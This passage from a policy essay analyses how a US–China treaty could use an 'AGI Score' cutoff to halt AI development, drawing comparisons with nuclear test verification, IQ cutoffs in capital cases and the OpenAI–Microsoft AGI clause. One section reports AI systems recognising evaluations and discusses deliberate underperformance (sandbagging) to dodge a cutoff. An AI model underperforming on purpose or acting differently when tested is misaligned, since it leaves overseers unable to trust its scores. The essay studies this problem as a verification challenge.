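where b is how quickly the signal grows with yield and a depends on the test site. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, lists the density of the rock, how much water it holds and the depth of the water table among the factors that affect the signal.

A wrong value for *a* can make a legal test look illegal. Suppose *b* is 0.75, and an American analyst uses a value of *a* from Nevada that is 0.2 too low for the Soviet site. A 100-kiloton Soviet test will look like a 185-kiloton one, because 10^(0.2/0.75) is about 1.85. Watching more tests won't reveal the mistake, since the analyst will overestimate the yield of every explosion at that site by 85%.

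The two governments had a dispute much like this in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves unusually well, which made explosions there look bigger than they were. Random error made the dispute harder to settle. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a test estimated at 150 kilotons could be anything from 75 to 300.

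### Calibration and accidental breaches

Calibration dealt with much of the problem. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The scientists could use a hydrodynamic method, which tracks the shock wave through the ground near the explosion and does not depend on how well distant rock carries seismic waves. Once they knew an explosion's yield, they could compare it with the seismic signal and correct the value of *a* for that site.

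The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the success of these experiments led to ratification. The final protocol provided for seismic and hydrodynamic measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Arms Control Association lists on-site inspections as a third means of verification.

Starting measurement at 50 kilotons, a third of the limit, was sensible because it gave each side more explosions on which to calibrate its instruments. It also meant that the other country would probably already be measuring any test that turned out much larger than planned. A test planned at 50 kilotons or less could break the limit only if its yield was more than three times the plan.

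The two governments also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, according to FAS. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either country could ask for consultations about them. The governments did not precisely define "slight" or the evidence needed to show that a breach was unintended.

*The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a technical report, attributes this allowance to the difficulty of predicting the exact yield of one's own weapon. Suppose yields vary around the planned value with a standard deviation of 10%. A country that plans a test at the 150-kiloton limit will exceed it half the time. To reduce the chance to 5%, it has to plan for about 129 kilotons. Without the allowance, a government would have to plan its tests below the limit or risk an accusation whenever a yield was slightly higher than planned.

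Like weapons designers, AI developers have trouble predicting results before they build something, but they can't aim for an AGI Score of 78 the way a weapons designer can aim for 129 kilotons. An accidental breach would also have more lasting effects. A nuclear test that yields 155 kilotons instead of 150 is over in moments and changes little afterwards, but a developer can keep an AI system that exceeds a cutoff, copy it, or use it to build another.

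Measuring an AI system is also harder than measuring an explosion. Seismic waves cross borders, so a government can measure a rival's nuclear test from abroad, but it can test a rival's secret model only if someone provides access. An explosion also has a definite yield, so people can check one method of measuring it against another. No AI system has an independently known level of general intelligence that testers could use to calibrate an AGI Score.

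### IQ scores and the death penalty

IQ is closer to what an AGI Score is meant to measure, and American courts have used it as a cutoff for more than twenty years. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution forbids the execution of people with intellectual disability, but it left the states to decide how to apply this rule. Alabama requires a defendant to prove an IQ of 70 or below and serious difficulties with everyday functioning, both beginning before age 18. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 70 is two standard deviations below average.

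Florida once barred defendants from presenting other evidence of disability unless they had a score of 70 or below. Florida courts rejected Freddie Lee Hall's claim because his seven valid scores were all between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed that decision because Florida had treated the score as conclusive when experts would have considered other evidence, and had ignored the test's margin of error. The Court added that even several similar scores may not be conclusive, since a flawed test, or one given in a consistently flawed way, can produce the same wrong result repeatedly.

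In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), U.S. Supreme Court Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Samuel Alito still disagree about how far *Hall* limits IQ cutoffs. Sotomayor stresses that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number", so courts must consider other evidence when a score's error range reaches 70. Alito reads *Hall* as allowing a state to reject a claim based on IQ alone if it accounts for measurement error.

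Alito points out that *Hall* did not specify how wide the error range should be. If a defendant scores 75 on a test with a standard error of 3 points, one standard error either way gives a 68% range of 72 to 78, which excludes 70, while two give a 95% range of 69 to 81, which includes it. Two judges could therefore accept the same score and standard error and still disagree about whether the defendant may present more evidence.

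In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not narrow a test's range of error on the basis of facts about the person tested. Moore had a score of 74, with a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had decided that his true IQ was probably in the upper part of that range, because he might have been depressed during the test and had a strong reason to do badly on it, since a high score could lead to his execution.

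Like a prisoner, a developer near a halt cutoff would want a low score. A prisoner can deliberately give wrong answers, but a developer can also alter the AI system before it is tested. Copying the *Moore* rule into a treaty and ignoring motives to underperform would therefore be riskier than the Court's decision was.

### Five scores in Hamm v. Smith

An Alabama court convicted Joseph Smith of murder in 1998. By the time a federal court examined his claim of intellectual disability, he had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The judge found that the scores made it a close case, considered how Smith had coped at school and in daily life, and concluded that he was intellectually disabled.

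The two most recent tests went against the interests of the side that arranged them. The state's expert measured Smith's IQ at 74, and Smith's own expert measured it at 78. A 4-point gap is ordinary when each test has a standard error of about 3, so there is no reason to suspect either examiner of slanting the result. Although standardised testing produced similar scores, the experts disagreed about what they meant. The state's expert judged Smith's true ability to be in the low average range, while Smith's expert thought the scores, taken with other evidence, were consistent with an intellectual disability.

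Alabama argued that courts must consider the combined effect of all the scores, and suggested several methods. One is a composite score, which treats the tests as parts of one longer test. If n tests are equally reliable and have the same correlation r with one another, the composite is

composite = 100 − D / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

where D is the total number of points by which the scores fall short of 100. Smith's five scores fall short by 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26, so D is 127. If the correlation is 0.9, his composite is 73.5, and if it is 0.8, the composite is 72.3. Both are below his average of 74.6, because scoring that low on all five tests is rarer than scoring that low on one.

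The next table compares methods. The composite ranges are illustrations that assume a standard error of 3 points on each test.

| Method | Result for Smith | Includes 70 or below? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Average score | 74.6 | No |
| Median score | 74 | No |
| Composite, 95% range, correlation 0.9 | 70.8 to 76.3 | No |
| Composite, 95% range, correlation 0.8 | 69.4 to 75.2 | Yes |
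| Lowest score, less one standard error | 69 | Yes |

Alito would let courts use any reasonable method, including a composite, the median or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. He strongly objected to relying on the bottom of the range for the lowest score. A person with eleven scores above 80 and one of 71 would pass that test, although the 71 would almost certainly be a fluke. He also argued that Smith had to show that his IQ was 70 or below, not merely that it could be. A score of 72 with a standard error of 3 shows that the true IQ could be 70 or below, but if that score were the only evidence and errors followed a bell curve, the chance that it was would be about 25%.

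Sotomayor replied that the trial judge had not relied on the lowest score alone. All the experts had considered the whole set of scores alongside other evidence, and none had used a formula to combine the scores. She noted that nobody in the case claimed the Constitution required one method.

Experts also disagree about the direction of the errors. Alito cited psychologists who think higher scores are usually more accurate, because anxiety, poor sleep and lack of effort lower a score while little can raise it. Sotomayor cited a brief in which an association of disability specialists argued that several scores close to the boundary may mean the true score is even lower. The association attributed this to regression to the mean, but that would ordinarily move an estimate up towards 100. The composite formula is a better reason for the association's conclusion.

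On May 21, 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding how to combine the scores. The 5-to-4 dismissal left in place the ruling that spared Smith from execution, according to States Newsroom's *U.S. Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate from execution* (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that the Court has still not resolved whether and how states may consider multiple scores. Justice Clarence Thomas would have overruled *Atkins*, partly because he considers it unworkable.

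These disagreements arose even though psychologists had developed IQ tests for people, given them to large samples and estimated their standard errors. The AGI Score has no measured standard error and no established meaning in machines. When IQ scores were inconclusive, courts could also consider evidence of how a person manages school, money and daily life. The nearest equivalent for AI would be direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but using it would make the general score only one part of the decision.

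Courts can also decide slowly, because a prisoner stays in prison while lawyers argue. The Supreme Court dismissed Smith's case 24 years after *Atkins*. GPT-5 came out less than two and a half years after GPT-4, so a developer could release several new models before such a court ruled on the first.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In the third case, AGI itself was the cutoff. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but only for systems that fell short of AGI. The original contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that this definition became public when the contract was an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached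 AGI, according to Fortune (2024).

This gave the decision to OpenAI, which could free itself of obligations to Microsoft by declaring AGI. Microsoft's main remedy would have been to sue. Futurism, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company accepted it because it was so far behind on AI in 2019. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Under the Levels of AGI, such an agent could count as a narrow system, however well it wrote code.

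A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which cites the news site The Information, AGI would also have to generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

The profit test was less precise than it sounds, even though profit is easier to count than intelligence. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes wording from The Information that refers to systems with "the ability to generate" those profits. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had met the test before it earned the money, and the dispute would have depended on a business forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of general ability. A narrow system that placed advertisements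 could in principle earn $100 billion, while a far more capable system might earn nothing if its developer gave it away.

In October 2025, the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel's verdict:

| Term of the contract | When it would end |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
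| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| The exclusivity of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | When AGI arrived |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | In 2032, whether or not AGI had arrived |

Fixed dates limited some of what the companies could gain or lose in a dispute over AGI. The panel could shorten Microsoft's access to research methods by at most about five years. Its verdict could make Microsoft's rights to models and products non-exclusive, but those rights would last through 2032. Although the agreement defined AGI and had a panel to apply the definition, it also set limits on computing power for any models that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's intellectual property in pursuit of AGI before a declaration.

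The companies never published criteria for the panel. The Decoder reported soon after the announcement that there was no information about its standards or members. The panel would presumably have started from the definition in the contract, and Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed. But the phrase "most economically valuable work" does not specify which jobs count, how to weight them or which workers a system has to outperform. The companies do not appear to have published a benchmark or pass mark, so an outsider could not have checked the panel's verdict.

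The panel doesn't appear to have ruled on anything before the companies changed the contract again. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, but those rights are no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, agrees. OpenAI's president declared five months later that the age of AGI had begun, but by then the revenue payments no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached.

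The companies had commercial reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell its products through other cloud providers, so the difficulty of defining AGI may not be why they dropped the clause. But OpenAI did say that the amended agreement gave both companies greater predictability, and fixed dates and a cap on payments are more predictable than a panel's opinion.

A court might not have defined AGI for them either. Musk's lawsuit was partly about OpenAI's mission to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, yet the trial largely avoided the concept. The Information reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury "this isn't a technical case" and barred the lawyers from going into detail about the risks of AGI. She could do this because the legal question was whether OpenAI had broken a promise, not whether any system was an AGI. Judges in a dispute over a halt criterion would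 find it harder to avoid deciding whether a system was an AGI.

### Measurement, margins and disputes compared

| | Nuclear tests | IQ cutoff | AGI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | Each government measures the other's tests | Psychologists, often hired by opposing sides | OpenAI's board at first; from October 2025, OpenAI declares and a panel verifies |
| Margin allowed | One or two slight, accidental breaches a year | The test's standard error, at a confidence level the Supreme Court has not set | None made public |
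| Who settles disputes | The two governments, through consultations | Judges, with appeals | The panel; before that, Microsoft could sue |
| Position in late 2026 | In force since 1990 | In force, with no settled way to combine scores | Apparently dropped in April 2026 |

The nuclear treaty is the only one of the three that binds rival states. Neither country had to take the other's word about its tests or accept an outside judge. This suits governments that don't trust each other, but it worked because both could collect evidence about the same physical quantity. If American and Chinese testers disagreed about whether an AI system's saved notes counted as memory, they could consult each other, but no further measurement would show which rule was correct.

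The margins also protect different parties. The nuclear allowance protected a government that had made an honest mistake. In death-penalty cases, the standard error mainly protects the defendant, because a wrongful execution is irreversible. The parties to a halt would have to decide whether an uncertain score should favour the developer or everyone else, who might be in danger. If the cutoff was 90 and a system scored 88 with a standard error of 3, favouring the developer would let development continue, while favouring everyone else would probably stop it. American courts can favour the defendant because the Supreme Court has authority over every state, but no court has comparable authority over the United States and China.

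The AGI clause would need the largest change, because a halt criterion would reverse the developer's incentive. OpenAI stood to gain by announcing AGI, so Microsoft needed protection against a false or early announcement, which a panel that checked OpenAI's claims could provide. Under a halt criterion, a developer would lose by announcing AGI. If it said nothing, a panel that acted only after a declaration would never meet. Someone other than the developer would need the power to start the process and obtain the model for testing.

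The companies could also replace the clause with dates because they were dividing money. A payment schedule that ends in 2030 still works if AGI arrives in 2028 or 2035. A date is much less useful for preventing a catastrophe. A halt set for 2030 would come too late if a dangerous system appeared in 2028, and years too early if none appeared until 2035.

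## How a treaty could use these scores

By late 2026, the United States and China were discussing limits on AI without defining them. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If that term now covers AI in general, a treaty to halt development at superintelligence would need another name for that threshold.

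The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They were further apart on wider rules, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

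Britain wants a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. He hopes to agree the compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) says the government will put an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home.

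The British proposal contains no AGI level or score, and the reports of the American and Chinese talks mention none. The most likely place for one is the guardrail on independent checks, because outside experts would need some way to test AI systems.

### When the developer wants a low score

Most safeguards in AI testing, such as secret questions, are meant to prevent inflated scores. They would not help much under a halt criterion, because the developer of a system near the cutoff would want a low score, and its government might too. The developer could even use the rule against memorised answers to lower the score, by arguing that its model had memorised some of its correct answers and should lose those points.

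A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. Solving a set of secret problems shows that a system can solve problems of that kind, but a system may fail because it lacks the ability, had a poor harness, or did not do its best.

Suppose a system scores 88, the cutoff is 90 and the standard error is 3. If random error were the only problem and testers had no other information, there would be about a 25% chance that the true score was 90 or more. The standard error does not account for deliberate underperformance, so the real chance could be higher by a large and unknown amount.

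AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a system behaves as intended. These tests measured behaviour rather than ability, and a system that recognises a test does not necessarily do badly on purpose. But anyone who relies on a capability score has to assume that the system tried as hard in the test as it would elsewhere, and this is becoming harder to check.

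The problem would affect both main parties to a treaty. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Developers still want to impress customers, which provides a partial check. If a company advertised a system that could run a project for months, but it failed the treaty's memory tests, other governments could ask why. But this check doesn't cover systems that a company keeps for its own use, such as one that automates AI research.

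### Access, secrecy and time

Testers can't score a system they can't access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has tested unreleased models for years but has no legal power to make companies share them, so it relies on their goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. AISI was still publishing results from pre-release tests in December, so it had not lost all access. But if American companies can refuse an ally's testers, a treaty would have to require them to admit China's.

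Compulsory access would also expose valuable secrets. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, so a developer would want foreign testers to work on its premises. The testers would then have to bring their secret questions into a building the developer controls. Secure computing could help protect both sides, and Google DeepMind began a pilot of such testing in August. But rival governments would have to trust the equipment.

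The two governments would also have to agree on who writes the questions. If American officials wrote all of them, China could not check that they were fair without seeing them before the test, and then they would no longer be secret from a party with an interest in the result. Each government could instead write half the questions and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its half before the test. It would reveal the questions afterwards, and anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed them.

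This would prevent tampering but not slanted questions. Suppose the system that scores 88 is American. It might score 84 on the American questions and 92 on the Chinese ones, for an average of 88. Each government would then have a result that supported its position. This could happen without cheating, because one set of questions might be harder than the other. Revealing the questions would also mean they could be used for only one test.

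Some tests are also slow, especially those of long-term memory storage, which can take days. Suppose the system that scores 88 gets 6 of the 10 possible points for memory storage and 82 from the other nine domains. Until the memory tests finish, testers know only that the total will be between 82 and 92. The treaty would have to state whether the developer may continue training in the meantime. Repeating a week-long test nine times would take nine weeks, or one week if nine copies of the system were tested at once.

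The most serious delay comes before testing, because developers must train a system before anyone can score it. Inspectors could test checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, but an unfinished model may score far below the finished one. The finished system would also still exist after a halt. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that exceeded the training limit in their draft treaty. Developers had openly released the weights of many of them, so nobody could prevent people from using those models. A treaty with a cutoff at 90 would need a separate rule for the system that crossed it, such as one requiring its weights to be locked up or restricting who may run it.

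### Four designs for one system at 88

A treaty could attach different consequences to a score. The table compares four designs on the five requirements for a halt criterion: clear wording, reproducible results, resistance to manipulation, a link to danger, and timing.

| | Automatic halt at 90 | Halt with a margin of error | Expert review from 85 | Score combined with danger tests or compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
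| Clear wording | Yes, if an annex defines the test | Yes, if the treaty fixes the margin | Clear trigger, open-ended verdict | Clear for compute, harder for danger tests |
| Reproducible | Often not near 90 | Often not near the new line | Panel can examine why scores differ | Compute is easier to check than a score |
| Hard to manipulate | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Tracks danger | Unproven | Unproven | Depends on the panel's evidence | Better, if the danger tests are good |
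| Early enough | No | Slightly earlier if the margin favours caution | Only if training stops during the review | Yes, if a compute limit applies before training |
| **System at 88** | Continues | Depends on whom the margin favours | Goes to the panel | Depends on the other evidence |

The simplest design is an automatic halt when a system scores 90 or more. The system that scored 88 is below the cutoff, so its developer can continue. But a rival government may ask for another test, and the treaty would have to limit how often it can ask. If the system's true score is exactly 88, each test has about a 25% chance of giving 90 or more. Over five independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 77%, so if a single result were enough to trigger a halt, a rival could probably force one by asking for repeated tests.

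A treaty can allow for measurement error by setting the cutoff below or above 90. For one-sided 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, or about 5 points. If the treaty halts any system that could plausibly have reached 90, the cutoff is about 85 and the system at 88 must stop. If it halts only systems that have almost certainly reached 90, the cutoff is about 95 and the system at 88 may continue.

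The margin only moves the cutoff, so governments would argue about systems near 85 or 95 instead of 90. Basing the margin on the measured standard error would also give governments a reason to influence that measurement. If the error rose from 3 points to 5, the version that favours developers would not require a halt until about 98, so developers would benefit from a less reliable test. Drafters could prevent this by writing a fixed margin into the treaty, but that would have the same effect as choosing a different cutoff.

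In the third design, a score of 85 starts a review by an expert panel instead of a halt. The panel could examine why two testers disagreed, whether the system seemed to underperform, and what it can do in biology or hacking. This makes much better use of a score of 88, but the voting rule may matter more than the evidence. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty contains two opposite rules. The council that governs the agreement acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a new measure. Inspectors from both countries must approve any training run above a certain size, so either country can block a run.

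Suppose the panel is half American and half Chinese and the system at 88 belongs to an American company. If development continues unless the panel agrees to halt it, the American members can protect the company. If it stops unless the panel agrees to let it continue, the Chinese members can hold back a competitor. A neutral chair could break the tie, but the two governments would have to agree on the chair, who could end up making the decision alone.

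The fourth design combines the score with other evidence. Suppose the score identifies 50% of dangerous systems and a set of danger tests identifies 70%. Each also wrongly flags 10% of harmless systems, and their errors are independent. If either result is enough to trigger a halt, the treaty stops 85% of dangerous systems and 19% of harmless ones. If it requires both, it stops only 35% of dangerous systems and 1% of harmless ones.

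If the system that scored 88 can design a pathogen, only the first rule stops it, and that rule's danger test would have stopped it without the score.

A score is more useful alongside a limit on computing power. Officials can enforce the limit before training, then use scores to decide whether to change it. If a system trained just under the limit scores 88 when testers expected about 70, developers have probably become more efficient and the limit is too high. An error of 3 points hardly matters, since 85 or 91 would lead to the same conclusion. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes a similar arrangement, in which a technical body may test new models confidentially to update the training limits. Developers would still want low scores, to keep the limit from falling, but the treaty would no longer depend on a score to stop a dangerous training run.

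### Limiting computing power before training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that. Their draft requires developers to report and get permission for any training run above 10²² operations, and bans runs above 10²⁴.

These limits are much easier to check than a score. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft requires larger clusters to be in monitored facilities. To break the upper limit secretly, a government would therefore have to hide a large cluster or run a small one for years.

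The limits are also very strict. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, at least ten times the upper limit, yet its AGI Score is only 27%. If the right cutoff is a score of 90, the draft would stop many systems unnecessarily. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider overshooting the dangerous point far worse. They also note that arms treaties have set limits below what countries already had. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

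A fixed limit on computing power weakens over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could do what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. To slow this, the draft also restricts research on more powerful general-purpose AI. Inspectors would have to monitor perhaps tens of thousands of researchers as well as chips, which is much more intrusive than giving a finished model an exam. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a new method needing far less computing power could defeat the agreement.

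### Banning particular abilities

A lawyer's 2025 post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argues that the trigger for a ban should instead be specific abilities that make human extinction possible. It gives replicating without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale and systematic deception as illustrative examples. It also recommends holding developers liable whatever they intended. Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could cause human extinction, but the post objects that a rule defined by that outcome can't take effect until the outcome has happened.

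A rule based on dangerous capabilities has an advantage over one based on a general score. The treaty would prohibit the system that scored 88 if it could copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running, even if it couldn't recognise a melody or remember last week. It would allow a harmless system that scored 92.

The post compares these abilities to nuclear thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and calls for equally precise AI rules. International inspectors use these amounts to judge whether someone could make a bomb, not to limit what every country may own. But "systematic deception" has no unit like the kilogram. Drafters would have to choose tasks and pass marks for it, as they would for an AGI Score. A developer would have the same reason to want a failing result, and that incentive could affect a test result but not the weight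 of plutonium.

The comparison with plutonium arguably favours a limit on computing power, which the post calls a blunt proxy that company lawyers will find ways around. Plutonium and chips are both inputs, so inspectors can weigh the plutonium before anyone builds a bomb and count the chips before anyone trains a model. But someone usually has to build a system to find out whether it can copy itself.

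### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses both abilities and computing power to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. The duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose the kind of risk the law addresses. The Commission can also apply these duties to models below the threshold, partly on the basis of benchmark results.

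This presumption spares regulators from proving what a model can do before the duties apply. A mistaken presumption is tolerable because the duties include testing for risks and reporting serious incidents but not stopping development, which would do much more harm if required by mistake.

A halt treaty could still borrow the presumption by treating any system trained with more than a stated amount of computing power as having reached 90 unless its developer proved otherwise. But the obvious proof would be a low test score, which developers would have reason to produce. The owner of the system at 88 would offer that result and ask to continue. The presumption would work better if developers had to give evidence that is harder for them to influence, such as inspectors' records showing that a model was trained only for a narrow task.

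A definition based on matching the most advanced models would not suit a halt. Some models are always the most advanced, so a treaty that banned systems meeting this definition would apply to the best systems of the day, however weak they were.

### Who may change the test

Any test written for a treaty meant to last for decades would become obsolete during that time, because questions leak and strong systems reach full marks. If the parties keep the old test, it will stop distinguishing between new systems. If they use a living benchmark, which gains new tasks over time, they will change an obligation that governments have already accepted.

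A small revision to the tests can change whether a treaty requires a halt, even if the AI system stays the same. Suppose a system scores 88 and earns none of the 2 points for music tests. A new edition drops those tests and assigns the 2 points to managing a long project, which the system does well. Its score rises to 90, the treaty's threshold, and its developer must halt. A rival government might have proposed the revision for good technical reasons, because it knew the revision would force a halt, or both.

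Aguilera Briones argues that revisions should apply only to future results, that every change should be recorded, and that old results should remain interpretable. The first rule would protect the developer in the example from a halt based on a result it already had. But it would also let a system keep its clearance after a better test showed it was dangerous, and developers would hurry to have their systems tested before a stricter edition came out.

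It is hard to keep old results interpretable after a test is revised, even if the revision is fair and public. Aguilera Briones gives the example of the ARC-AGI puzzles, whose makers announced and justified the move from the first edition to the second. Scores on the two editions are still not directly comparable.

Testers could link two editions of the test by giving both to the same set of frozen systems. If ten reference systems scored an average of 3 points lower on the new edition, the treaty could lower its cutoff from 90 to 87. The system that scored 88 on the old edition would probably score about 85 on the new one, still 2 points below the cutoff. The link would become less reliable as new kinds of system appeared, because harder memory tasks might lower the old systems' scores by 3 points without affecting a new system's score.

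A treaty must also give someone the power to approve revisions. In the draft that MIRI summarises, the technical body can update most definitions, but the United States or China can veto a change. Fundamental changes need consensus, and the parties hold a review conference every three years. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the computing limits for up to 30 days without approval. A country can leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice.

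*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same computing limits but a different voting rule. A 15-member council can change the limits by a majority of those present and voting, and only ten members have to be present, so six countries could tighten the limits for everyone. A veto would probably keep an outdated test in place, because the country with the leading company can refuse a stricter one. Majority voting avoids this, but the United States and China would be less likely to sign a treaty that let six other countries halt their companies' AI development.

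The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the result binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let members vote to replace leaked questions with equivalent ones, but require ratification to add a domain or lower a cutoff. The parties would probably still argue about which questions are equivalent.

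Most countries would have little say in writing the first edition. Aguilera Briones calls them "definition-takers" because they apply standards that laboratories and powerful states wrote. A country could still gain some influence by training enough experts to repeat a test, dispute a result and refuse a particular revision, which Aguilera Briones argues is much cheaper than building its own AI industry. Without those experts, it would have to accept an American or Chinese laboratory's word that a system scored 88. But if countries in a halt treaty could refuse revisions, a company could move its work to one that still used the easier rule.

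Limits on computing power need revision too, but the parties could agree on a schedule when they sign the treaty. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year to match the estimated improvement in algorithms, it would drop from 10²⁴ operations to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and to 10²², where monitoring begins in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, after a little over four. The estimate could prove wrong, but every government would know in advance what it had accepted. Nobody can write a similar schedule for replacing the questions in a test of general intelligence, because the right new questions depend on what future systems can do.
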